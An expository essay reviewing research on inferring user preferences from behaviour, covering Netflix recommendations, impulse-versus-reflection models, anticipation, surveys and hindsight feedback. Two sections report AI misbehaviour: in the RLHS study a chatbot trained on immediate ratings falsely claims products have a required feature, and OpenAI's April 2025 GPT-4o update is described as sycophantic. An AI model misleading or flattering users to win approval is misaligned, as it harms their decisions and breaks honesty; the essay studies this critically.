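Netflix subscribers pay a fixed fee whatever they watch, so the company can't use prices to work out how much they value a film. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses viewing records from about 2 million American users over 35 days in early 2025, with a catalogue of about 7,000 titles.

Their model gives each title a score *v* for each user on each day. The score depends on what the person has watched before, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends the title. The chance that the person watches title *j* follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1:

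P(j) = exp(vⱼ) / (1 + Σ exp(vₖ))

The sum covers every title, and the 1 stands for watching nothing. Engagement is the probability that the person watches anything that day. Suppose there are only two titles, with scores of −1 and −2. The person watches the first with probability 24% and the second with probability 9%, so engagement is 33%. If recommending the first title adds 1.1 to its score, these probabilities become 49% and 6%, and engagement rises to 55%.

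The difficulty is that Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably have watched them anyway. The researchers used the random variation that Netflix builds into its recommendations to deal with this. They then checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix showed some kinds of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with the results.

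According to the model, engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to a standard method from about ten years earlier, by 12% if it recommended the same popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it chose at random. People are also more likely to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them than an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. The researchers attribute 51% of this difference to the person's existing tastes, 7% to the effect that a recommendation has on anybody, and 42% to picking people who respond especially strongly to the recommendation.

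These results are good evidence about what makes people press play. They contain much less about enjoyment, for reasons that start with how the researchers define a choice:

- Watching for a set number of minutes counts as choosing a title, whether the person loves it or gives up soon afterwards.
- If someone watches several titles in a day, the model counts one of them, picked at random.
- An evening spent reading descriptions and playing trailers counts as watching nothing, exactly like an evening without opening Netflix.

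Zielnicki and colleagues point out that people learn how much they like a film only by watching it, so the score reflects what they expected. A picture that made a dull film look exciting would produce just as large a recommendation bonus. The researchers say that more engagement tends to go with satisfaction and keeping subscribers, but they decline to make precise claims about how much recommendations are worth to users.

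Netflix could fill part of the gap by asking a random sample of viewers how much they expect to enjoy a film and, afterwards, how much they enjoyed it. If enjoyment fell well short of expectations on average, that would suggest a forecast error or misleading artwork. Netflix could also ask people who close the app without playing anything whether they enjoyed browsing. Those who say yes would be getting a benefit that the model counts as zero.

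### Swiping, loot boxes and browsing without buying

Anticipation and the pleasure of choosing are more plausible motives for swiping through dating profiles, buying mystery items in games and looking at houses online than for watching a video. The evidence from feeds and films doesn't carry over easily to these activities. Allcott and colleagues included web browsers in their experiment, but they would have counted time spent looking at houses only as part of total browser use, along with news, email and everything else.

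Someone who swipes every night on a dating app but never writes to anybody may enjoy the hope of a match, like judging profiles, or swipe from habit. The app's flattering notifications may also lead them to greatly overestimate how many people are interested in them. To find out why people swipe, the app could offer some users a clearly labelled mode that shows profiles from a distant city, where no match is possible. People who swipe for hope should soon lose interest, while those who like judging profiles should carry on. Habitual users might also carry on, but they should report less pleasure and be more willing to accept a limit on swiping.

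A loot box is a purchase in a video game whose contents the player learns only after paying. Suppose a box costs $3 and has a 1% chance of containing an item worth $100 to the player, and otherwise contains something worth $1. On average the contents are worth $1.99. A player who thinks the chance is 3% values the contents at $3.97 and believes the box is a bargain. Another player knows the odds and pays the extra $1.01 for the excitement of opening it. A third also knows the odds, but can't stop buying. The game's sales records would look the same for all three.

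Telling players the true odds should put off the player who overestimated them, if that player reads and believes the figure. An offer to set a monthly spending limit should appeal most to the one who can't stop. To check that the remaining player enjoys the anticipation, the company could give boxes to one random group and the equivalent of $1.99 in items to another, then ask how people feel before anyone opens a box. This would improve on the Dutch lottery experiment, because both groups would get a present of the same average value. Delaying the opening by a minute for some players would show whether they like the wait or only put up with it.

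An extra problem for shops and property sites is that people who never buy may still be trying to. Someone who fills an online basket and leaves may have enjoyed filling it, or may have been put off by the delivery charge on the last page. If the shop showed the charge from the start, abandoned baskets would be better evidence of browsing for pleasure, although some shoppers would just be comparing prices.

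A property site could ask people whether they plan to move within a year and clearly mark which houses have already sold. Serious buyers should mostly skip the sold houses, except a few they use to judge prices. Someone who likes imagining a life in each house can enjoy a sold one almost as much as one still for sale. The site would still need to ask people afterwards whether they were glad they had spent the time browsing.

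## Learning methods that model why the user acted

A property site can ask a few thousand visitors whether they plan to move, but to apply the answers to everyone else, it needs a model of how people's motives lead to their clicks. Kleinberg et al. (2023) compare this to sonar in *The Inversion Problem*. A submarine crew can measure only how long a sound takes to return, but they can convert that time into a distance because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Without that physics, more echoes wouldn't help the crew work out the distance. Similarly, more clicks help a system predict clicks, but it can't infer what people want from them without a model of how motives lead to clicks.

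The paper's main example is an audit of Facebook. The algorithm that ranks posts placed posts by friends of another race or religion lower, even though users said they valued them about as much as other friends' posts. The algorithm that suggests new friends did not show this bias. The paper attributes the difference to people scrolling automatically but choosing friends deliberately, so that only the first algorithm learned from snap reactions. A platform could therefore compare quick actions, such as clicks, with slower ones, such as comments, and look most closely at content where the two differ.

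This comparison would miss savouring, because people can deliberately save villa listings without wanting to go. *The Inversion Problem* defines preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. Like other definitions based on considered choice, this one doesn't distinguish wanting a trip from wanting to look forward to one.

### An impulsive system and a reflective one

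Three of the paper's four authors had already built a formal model of one inner conflict, which they illustrated with the party guest and the crisps. In this model, Kleinberg and colleagues describe a user going through a stream of items, such as posts, videos or holiday listings. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the user's reflective system, for as long as that system is still interested.
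- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective system wants another.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the user's impulsive system. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The impulsive system reacts first. If an item appeals to it, the user moves to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective system decides whether to leave. It also decides whether to open the app, and it correctly predicts how the impulsive system will behave.

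A session therefore has two stages. The user first sees an average of 1/(1 − q) items that the reflective system wants, and gains *v* − *W* from each. They then see an average of p/(1 − p) more because they can't stop, and lose *W* on each. Adding the two stages gives

Items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish.

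| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Net utility to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

The last row applies only to people who start a session. Someone who foresees a loss of 4 won't open the app, so the platform would record sessions growing to ten items and then no sessions at all. In the model, this is why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. But some people arrive without deciding to, for example through a link from a friend, and they would view the 14 items and incur the loss.

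Better content can also lengthen sessions. If *p* were zero and *q* rose to 0.889, sessions would again average nine items, but each would be worth 9 to the user instead of 1. A method that uses only session length can't distinguish these two cases.

A little moreishness can be good for users if the items that appeal to the impulsive system are also better. Suppose *v* = 2 + *p*. The user then does best when *p* is about 0.55, where a session lasts 6.2 items and is worth 6.5 to the user. A platform that maximised session length would raise *p* to about 0.90, where a session lasts 14.5 items and is worth nothing to the user.

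### Learning from breaks, autoplay and menus

A platform can find out which case it is in by changing its design in a way that should affect impulsive and reflective users differently. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting breaks, which they treat as items with little value and little moreishness that leave the user's interest intact. They average a break's properties with those of the feed.

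Suppose one item in ten is a break with *v* = 0, *p* = 0 and *q* = 1. In the feed where *p* was 0.8, the averages become *v* = 1.8, *p* = 0.72 and *q* = 0.82. The breaks shorten sessions from 9 items to 8.1, counting the breaks themselves, and raise net utility from 1 to 1.87. In a feed where *p* was zero, the same breaks lengthen sessions from 5 items to 5.6 and lower net utility from 5 to 4.44. If many people leave as soon as they reach a break, that suggests they were staying on impulse.

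Autoplay should have the opposite effect, because it gives people fewer chances to stop and think. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. As a platform optimises for engagement, it can also track whether more people choose to add breaks, or whether sessions get longer while fewer people visit. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the designer has to assume how a break or autoplay affects people, because the data alone can't show it.

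The model also covers menus, where each extra option is another chance to tempt the impulsive system. If each preview has a 20% chance of tempting it, a menu of five has a 67% chance and a menu of twelve has a 93% chance. Maximising engagement therefore tends to produce longer menus than users would want. The model gives no value to the act of choosing, so it would undervalue a long menu for someone who enjoys comparing terraces.

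### Where anticipation fits the model

The model can represent savouring that the reflective system endorses. Someone who sets aside an hour to look at villas, enjoys it and stops when they have had enough has a high *v* and a low *p*. A break wouldn't make them leave. Breaks can help separate pleasures people endorse from urges they would rather resist, but they can't show whether the pleasure comes from planning a real trip or from imagining one.

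Savouring without reflection doesn't fit the model, because once the reflective system is done, the model counts every further item as a pure loss, however much the person is enjoying it. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they take the reflective system's preferences as the person's actual ones. That seems right for crisps, but less clearly right for a daydream that went on longer than planned and that the person is glad of the next morning.

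The choice can change whether a session has positive or negative value for the user. If each item in the second stage gives 0.6 units of pleasure and the formula includes it, then at *p* = 0.9 the user loses 0.4 instead of 1 on each of nine items. The session is then worth 5 − 3.6 = 1.4 instead of −4, even though the click log is the same.

The model also counts only what happens during a session, so it leaves out a commuter's pleasure in thinking about the villas they will look at that evening. It assumes that the reflective system correctly predicts what a session will be worth, so it cannot represent forecast errors.

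### Adding biases and beliefs to reward inference

Reward inference can include some of these missing motives. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an early example. Their learner considers many possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how they discount the future, whether they foresee their own temptations and how randomly they act. It then applies Bayes' rule:

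P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

Some people discount a reward *d* steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + *kd*). Such a person might take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

In one test, the learner received data on three lunch choices by the same person. The person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, reaching the café by a long detour that avoided passing a doughnut shop. Counting choices would suggest that the person preferred doughnuts. The learner assigned a 59% probability to a preference for the café, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. Of 50 human judges, 54% agreed. Both figures are close to even, and the margin of error on the second includes 50%. The test therefore shows that modelling a bias can reverse a conclusion, but not that the new conclusion is right.

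This learner would have trouble modelling someone who postpones a dinner to enjoy looking forward to it, because its discount factor never rises above 1. It would have to attribute the delay to noise or to the person's false belief that the restaurant was closed.

Later methods model other human traits. *Probe* (Li and Zhao, 2023) uses purchase records to estimate how far each shopper assumes that their future wants will resemble their present ones. The shoppers choose between buying one item and a discounted bundle that includes it. Because the method models forecast errors, it could misclassify savouring as a forecast error. Someone who buys a bundle of games because they like having games to look forward to would appear to overestimate how much they will play.

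*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that people already know how to get what they want. It proves that some methods can recover the goals of a person who is still learning, but that in other cases no method can guarantee this. These methods might help with someone planning their first few holidays, but a person who never books one gets no experience to learn from.

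*MindZero* (2026) infers a user's beliefs and goals while the user is still acting, so an assistant can offer help in time. In models of this kind, beliefs usually matter because they guide people towards their goals, but for someone who enjoys looking forward to a trip, believing that it is coming is also valuable in itself.

### Giving beliefs a value of their own

Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Quickest Change Detection of Time Inconsistent Anticipatory Agents*, does include this value by modelling decision-makers with the preferences that Caplin and Leahy described. In one example, a traveller chooses between a place she knows and a new one, each costing 2,000. The place she knows is worth 4,000 to her. In the simplest case, the new one is worth 6,000 times its final review score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Before seeing the score, she can pay a non-refundable deposit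 of up to 2,000 on the place she knows.

Without a deposit, she takes the new place if it scores above two-thirds, and her holiday is worth 2,333 on average after paying for it. With a full deposit, she always takes the familiar place, which is worth 2,000, so the deposit lowers the average value of her holiday by 333. It also raises her chance of going to the familiar place from two-thirds to certainty. She enjoys looking forward to going there, and this pleasure is worth β × 4,000 × the chance of going, where β is the weight she gives to anticipation. The deposit therefore adds 1,333β, and she pays it if β is above a quarter.

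A learner that ignored anticipation couldn't explain this deposit as a good decision, because the deposit only limits her options. It might infer that she had heard something bad about the new place. Real deposits are weaker evidence because they also reserve rooms and lock in prices.

Krishnamurthy analyses an observer, such as Airbnb, that already knows how travellers weigh anticipation and tries to detect a sudden change in demand from their decisions. An important open question, according to Krishnamurthy, is how to tell from records whether someone is anticipatory and what their utility function is.

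Another of the paper's examples, in which a gambler who enjoys suspense bets on a fair coin, shows why this is hard. The best stake is α/(2*b*(1 + α)), where α is the weight on excitement and *b* measures dislike of risk. Someone with α = 1 and *b* = 0.01 bets £25, and so does someone with α = 3 and *b* = 0.015, who cares three times as much about the excitement and dislikes risk more. An observer who saw only the stake couldn't tell them apart.

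### Guessing motives from a computer screen

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a less formal approach, using language models to guess people's motives. The system takes screenshots as someone works and describes what they are doing. A model then groups each day's observations, looking for tensions and recurring patterns, and proposes motives that would explain them. The system repeats this process across days to find motives that last. One observation can support several explanations, so the system doesn't have to commit early to one.

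Nine people rated statements that this system and one that mostly reports facts had made about them, on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated the new system's statements as much deeper (1.17 on average, against −0.37) but somewhat less accurate (1.30, against 1.72). The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant, so the researchers say the system gained depth without losing accuracy. With only nine people, that is weak evidence that the two systems are equally accurate.

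In a second test, an AI agent used the inferred motives to suggest ways of helping 12 other people with their tasks. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its suggestions 4.60 for addressing their underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for suggestions from an agent that considered only the task. Both sets of suggestions scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. For someone writing a report who kept switching to social media, the first agent proposed short pieces of work with planned pauses, while the second proposed an outline. This is good evidence that guesses about motives can improve help, but people can't easily check a statement about motives they were unaware of, and may agree with it because it sounds perceptive.

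Some of the system's errors are relevant to anticipation. It inferred that one man's evenings cooking with friends conflicted harmfully with his research. He agreed that the two competed for time but didn't consider this a problem. Another participant objected that the system had observed her only during spring break. A system instructed to look for tensions could easily interpret an evening spent looking at villas as avoidance of work. Its inferences would be more useful as hypotheses to test in an experiment.

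### A learner with a term for anticipation

None of these methods estimates how much someone values anticipation. The design that follows is a construction from the theory, not a published method.

Suppose a travel site runs a free draw for a short stay. An entrant has a chance π of winning, and after *n* days the site announces the winner, who travels at once. The value of the draw and its web page to the entrant is

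V = πR(1 − rn) + n · h · g(π) + k

Here *R* is the value of the stay and *r* is the share of it lost with each day of delay. A day spent certain of going gives *h* units of pleasure, and a day spent with a chance π of going gives a fraction g(π) of that, from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. The term *k* covers everything the page offers without any chance of winning, including daydreams, comparing rooms, curiosity and habit.

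The site could offer people small vouchers to switch between versions of the draw, and so put a price on three changes:

- **Vary the delay.** One more day changes the value by h · g(π) − rπR.
- **Reveal the outcome early.** Announcing the winner on the first day, with the same travel date, changes it by n · h · (π − g(π)).
- **Remove the chance of winning.** A page clearly labelled "for browsing only" leaves just *k*.

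Suppose an entrant has a 25% chance and a 30-day wait, and g(π) is the square root of π, so this chance gives half the pleasure of certainty. By the site's measurements, an extra day is worth 7.5p to them, early news costs them £1.50, and removing the chance costs them £27.25. The early-news figure gives *h* = 1.50/(30 × 0.25), or 20p a day. The entrant therefore gets 10p a day from hoping and loses 2.5p a day to delay. Subtracting £3 for 30 days of hope from the £27.25 and adding back 75p for 30 days of delay leaves £25. This is a quarter of *R*, so the stay is worth £100 to them.

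These answers depend on the square root, which we can't confirm from the choices. If the entrant's daily hope were greater by any multiple of π, and their daily loss from delay rose by the same amount, all three prices would stay the same. For example, if pleasure is proportional to the odds, someone who gains 20p from each day of looking forward to a certain stay and loses 10p of its value to each day's delay behaves exactly like someone who gains 15p and loses 5p. Running the draw at other odds wouldn't distinguish them. This is a slightly different form of the problem Ruth and Hugo posed.

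The learner therefore needs data on how people feel. The site could let a random half of volunteers enter the draw and ask everyone about their mood during the wait. The difference in average mood between the two groups would measure the pleasure of hoping, in points on a mood scale. The site could then convert those points into pounds by relating people's reported feelings to their choices, as Bernheim and colleagues did with guilt and pride.

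Further experiments could split *k* into its components. Offers of breaks or limits should appeal to people who browse against their wishes, and changing the variety of rooms should matter most to people who enjoy choosing. These effects could be hard to detect because an extra day in the example is worth less than 10p. People's feelings about a prize draw also may not carry over to a holiday they are paying for.

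### When the model of the user is wrong

A learner with the wrong model of the user can become confident in a wrong answer. In an example from a post by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to write a paper and does so on the last day. After she has waited six days, a learner that treats her as rational apart from random noise is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. When she writes it, the learner infers that her behavior is noisy and returns to roughly its original estimate of how much she cares. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

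Accurate predictions don't prevent such mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A system that models the person as enjoying boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A system that models the goal correctly but makes a few small errors could score lower, and a designer who compared the two on predictive accuracy would then choose the wrong one.

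Suppose someone browses holidays every night for a year and books one on the last night. Whether they enjoy browsing or are waiting for the right trip, they would act the same way on the other 364 nights, so only the booking helps distinguish the two explanations. The site may have no record of it, because the person might book by phone. Steinhardt and Evans point out that online records have systematic gaps like this. For example, they might show a student reading course notes but not taking the exam.

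Adding anticipation to the model creates a new risk of mistaking unwanted impulses for pleasure. A learner with a term for savouring but none for such impulses would count all forty refreshes in an evening as enjoyable. A company that earns money from long sessions would benefit from this error, so it should have to show that its estimate predicts what happens when it offers breaks or removes the chance of getting the item. Kleinberg and colleagues' model can make the opposite error by treating a pleasant daydream as a failure to stop.

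According to *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, a learner that doesn't know how rational someone is can't rule out that acting on its best guess will cause at least half the worst possible loss.

*The Inversion Problem* suggests that systems keep several explanations of a user's action open instead of settling on one. Even an incomplete model of users' motives can help. Search engines improved once their designers accounted for people's habit of clicking the top results even when better ones were further down, although the designers knew little else about what searchers were thinking.

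A system can also act sensibly before it has identified the right explanation. In the earlier example, adding breaks made a user who was stuck better off by 0.87 and a user who was enjoying every item worse off by 0.56. If those are the only two possibilities, the site should add breaks whenever the estimated chance that the user is stuck is above about 39%. Shorter breaks would harm the contented user less, so they would be worth adding at a lower chance if they still gave the stuck user an opportunity to leave.

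## Learning from surveys, return visits and hindsight

When someone browsing for a holiday clicks on a villa, the click partly reflects how much they enjoy imagining a stay there. A rating they give after a stay depends more on the villa itself. Several ways of learning preferences therefore gather evidence when anticipation no longer affects it, for example by asking people about a post they have already read, or by checking whether they still use a service months later.

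### Asking people about what they have seen

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes what platforms were doing at the time, based on a workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven were already asking users about individual items, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" The platform asks a small random sample of users, trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and adds the prediction to each item's score. YouTube's star ratings work in much the same way. Random sampling helps because a small minority of users often produces most of the clicks and likes.

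The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, then of two posts, the one with the higher prediction gets the better answer about 56% of the time. That is only slightly better than chance for any single choice, but ranking by these predictions can still change what a feed contains. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to its "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

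Answers also depend on the wording. Workshop participants said that "Do you like this post?" gets different answers from "Is this post good for the world?" They also said that people rarely give less than four out of five. Ratings of single items, such as YouTube's stars, miss regret about a whole evening, so some platforms ask about a whole session at the start of the next one. By then any excitement has had time to fade, but the survey misses anyone who was too annoyed to come back.

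Surveys about people's lives in general are harder to use. Changes to ranking typically shift measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in wellbeing between users with a major new ranking system and users who had gone without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such results don't show that platforms have no effect on wellbeing. But with measured effects this small, a platform that adjusted its feed every week in response to wellbeing surveys would mostly be following noise.

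### Checking whether people come back

Facebook once switched off some of its penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users. After a month, the group was viewing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active, according to evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Long-term use can therefore reveal effects that don't show up in short-term engagement.

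Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, built a model around this idea. They adapt Kleinberg and colleagues' impulsive and reflective systems, but study when people return instead of how long they stay. Each visit makes further visits more likely for a while, in two ways:

λ(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t−s)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t−s)) ], summing over past visits at times *s*

Here λ(t) is the rate of visits at time *t*, and μ is what that rate would be without the effect of earlier sessions. α₁ is the average number of further visits a session triggers through impulse, and α₂ is the average number it triggers through lasting value. Both depend on what the person saw in that session. β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which the two effects fade, and impulse is assumed to fade faster.

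Suppose β₁ is 4 per day and β₂ is 1 per day. A clickbait session has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, while a useful session has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4. Each session directly triggers 0.5 visits on average, but the clickbait session triggers only 0.04 visits after the first day, compared with 0.15 for the useful session. A platform that counted only visits within a day would prefer the clickbait session.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data on visits can separate the two effects if the effects fade at different speeds, the content is varied enough, and what people see does not depend on when they visited before. A feed that updates after every visit would normally break the last condition.

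The method was tested only on simulated users who behaved exactly as the model assumes. It found the items with the highest possible utility, whereas ranking by engagement lost about half the utility when impulse and value conflicted even slightly. One test used more than a million visits by a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that much data, so a platform would have to pool data from similar users, as the paper suggests.

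The data can show that one effect lasts longer than the other, but calling the longer one "utility" is the designer's assumption. Allcott and colleagues' experiment showed that habits can last too, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out long-term addiction. Savouring could also bring someone back every evening for months, and the model would assign lasting value to the listings whether or not the person wanted a trip. Success can also end the visits, as when someone on a dating site finds a partner.

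### Learning what people would ideally choose

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers trained models to predict both answers from people's responses to other articles. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new people, choosing it by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random.

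The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. Everyone read the recommended article, even if they had not chosen it, so the later ratings don't come only from people who found it appealing beforehand. Except in the first row, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
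| Before reading: the recommendation would make me better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| After reading: I enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| After reading: it made me better off | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| After reading: my time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |

People who got the ideal recommendation were also willing to pay 19% more for the service. The researchers conclude that neither approach is better on every measure. That seems right, because someone who wants ten minutes of fun should get the first kind of article.

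People form ideal preferences in advance, so these could also contain forecast errors. In this study, people reported almost as much benefit after reading the article as they had expected beforehand. But the recommendations based on ideal preferences included personal finance tips, while those based on actual preferences included a paternity scandal. Someone who has just read the tips doesn't yet know whether they will save any money, so feeling better off could itself be anticipation. Asking again a month later would help show whether the tips had been useful.

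Users can also tell a platform directly what they want to see. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that lists the interests it has inferred for each user in plain words and lets the user add or remove them. When 393 users reviewed 7,261 of these interests, they judged about 88.5% accurate. Their rejections exposed mistakes that could not have been found in a click log. In 41% of the rejections, users said they had viewed such content without being personally interested in it, and another 29% concerned passing interests.

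Guo and colleagues found that Instagram users who had declared interests liked 11.55% of the recommended videos that matched one and 9.90% of the others, but spent 10% less time on each matching video. Khambatta and colleagues similarly found that people approve more of what they ask for but engage with it less. Guo and colleagues didn't assign the videos at random, so the matching videos may have differed in other ways, such as length. Some people may also list "marathon training" as an interest mainly because they like to think of themselves as future runners.

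*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) warns that stated preferences alone are not a solution, because people often can't explain why they prefer something. It recommends predicting stated preferences alongside behaviour. The person browsing holidays may not know why they browse, and listing their interests on a form won't help them find out.

### Rating a chatbot before the television arrives

Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy usually rates the answer before the television arrives. They are rating the outcome that the answer promises, so a developer who trains on these ratings rewards the chatbot for making purchases sound good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express the problem as a difference between two values:

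Foresight value = E[U], given what the user believes after the conversation

Hindsight value = E[U], given how a separate simulation expects things to turn out

The chatbot can raise the foresight value by misleading the user. In Liang and colleagues' method, a language model plays a customer who talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy a product. The simulated customer then learns whether the product meets its needs before judging which of two conversations was better. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating, because its claims can't change whether the simulated product meets the customer's needs.

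In the main test, the chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer could not. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £1,000 when an £800 model would do scored 0.8. In one example, the customer needed an 8K screen, which none of the three products had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

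The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the service immediately, and buyers rated it again after learning whether the product met the requirement they had been given.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
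| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly the same for a chatbot that left people worse off and one that helped them. This is strong evidence that hindsight can expose forecast errors, including errors the system caused. It doesn't show that hindsight captures everything people value, because the researchers chose the requirements and their "true utility" counts only whether the product was suitable and what it cost. Their formal definition of utility also starts after the conversation ends, so a chatbot that gave someone an enjoyable hour of imagining a home cinema, without selling them anything, would score 0.

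*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message as later feedback. If someone asks for a yes or no and gets a paragraph, they will probably complain. The method shows the complaint to the model, checks which parts of the original answer are now less likely, and trains the model to avoid them. This needs no survey, but it catches only problems that the user notices during the conversation. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that ratings from the conversation can mislead when the consequences come later.

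*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) asks people to rank advice twice, first by what the person seeking it would most want now and then by what would help them in the longer term. Keeping the rankings separate is sensible, although the second is still a forecast. *Position* (2026) calls on AI companies to offer an optional mode that rewards later outcomes, such as reduced regret.

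People's ratings of an experience can change within two weeks. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who had set goals with a chatbot were at first 0.86 standard deviations more willing to recommend the experience than a control group. Two weeks later the gap had narrowed to 0.32, but the chatbot had still helped people make progress, as the paper's title indicates. A drop in satisfaction therefore doesn't prove that the earlier rating was a mistake.

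### An update that users liked

OpenAI has described what can happen when a company trains a model on users' immediate approval. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too quick to flatter people and agree with them. The updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It finished the release on 25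 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The episode concerns approval in the moment and doesn't isolate anticipation. People may have pressed thumbs-up because praise is pleasant, because they already agreed, or because the answer made their plans sound promising. Only the last reason has much to do with anticipation, but all three produce the same thumbs-up.

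### When to hold back a recommendation

A system that can estimate how things will turn out can also decide to recommend nothing. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose two rules for places to visit. One allows a recommendation only if the benefit of the visit is likely enough to exceed the cost of getting there:

Pr(benefit − travel cost ≥ 0) ≥ α

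The other allows it only if the expected regret relative to the best place the person could have chosen is at most a tolerance ε.

They tested the rules in a simulated city with 250 travellers. With an ordinary recommender, 36.7% of leisure trips left the traveller worse off. The best version of the regret rule reduced this to 22.8%, and reduced the share of travellers who would have done better choosing for themselves from 39.7% to 31.3%. It made no recommendation 45% of the time, compared with 33% for the ordinary recommender. Average utility rose from 0.089 to 0.242, about halfway to the 0.377 achieved with perfect knowledge of people's tastes. (The paper reports two-thirds, which doesn't match its own figures.) Too much caution also did harm, because a recommender that required 90% confidence never recommended anything.

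The simulation values a journey only for reaching the destination, and it gives no value to anticipation. Suppose booking the villa in the Maldives would leave the person browsing holidays £500 worse off. The first rule would hide the villa. But they have only a 0.1% chance of booking, so showing it costs them 50p on average. If looking at it gives them 60p worth of pleasure they are glad to have, they are better off seeing it. A rule for browsing should weight the harm of a bad trip by the chance of the person taking it.

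### What hindsight leaves out

In hindsight, people can also dismiss anticipation they enjoyed. In the Dutch lottery experiment, people with a free ticket were happier before the draw. The morning after a draw, someone who paid for a losing ticket may well call it a waste of money, and a system that learned only from that answer would assign no value to the week they spent enjoying the hope of winning.

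Suppose someone can buy either a lottery ticket or a cinema ticket six days in advance, for the same price. The lottery ticket, like most, turns out to be a losing one. The invented ratings below measure how much each ticket improves or worsens each day.

| When | Lottery ticket | Cinema ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Before (each of six days) | +2 | +0.5 |
| During (the day of the draw or film) | −1 | +3 |
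| After (the next day) | −2 | +1 |
| Average of the three ratings | −0.33 | +1.5 |
| Total over all eight days | +9 | +7 |

Ratings taken during the wait favour the lottery ticket, while ratings taken on the day itself or the day after favour the film. Averaging the three also favours the film, because it gives six days of hope no more weight than one evening. Adding up the days favours the lottery ticket, but with a four-day wait the totals would be 5 for the ticket and 6 for the film. A company that collected all three ratings accurately would still have to decide how to combine them.

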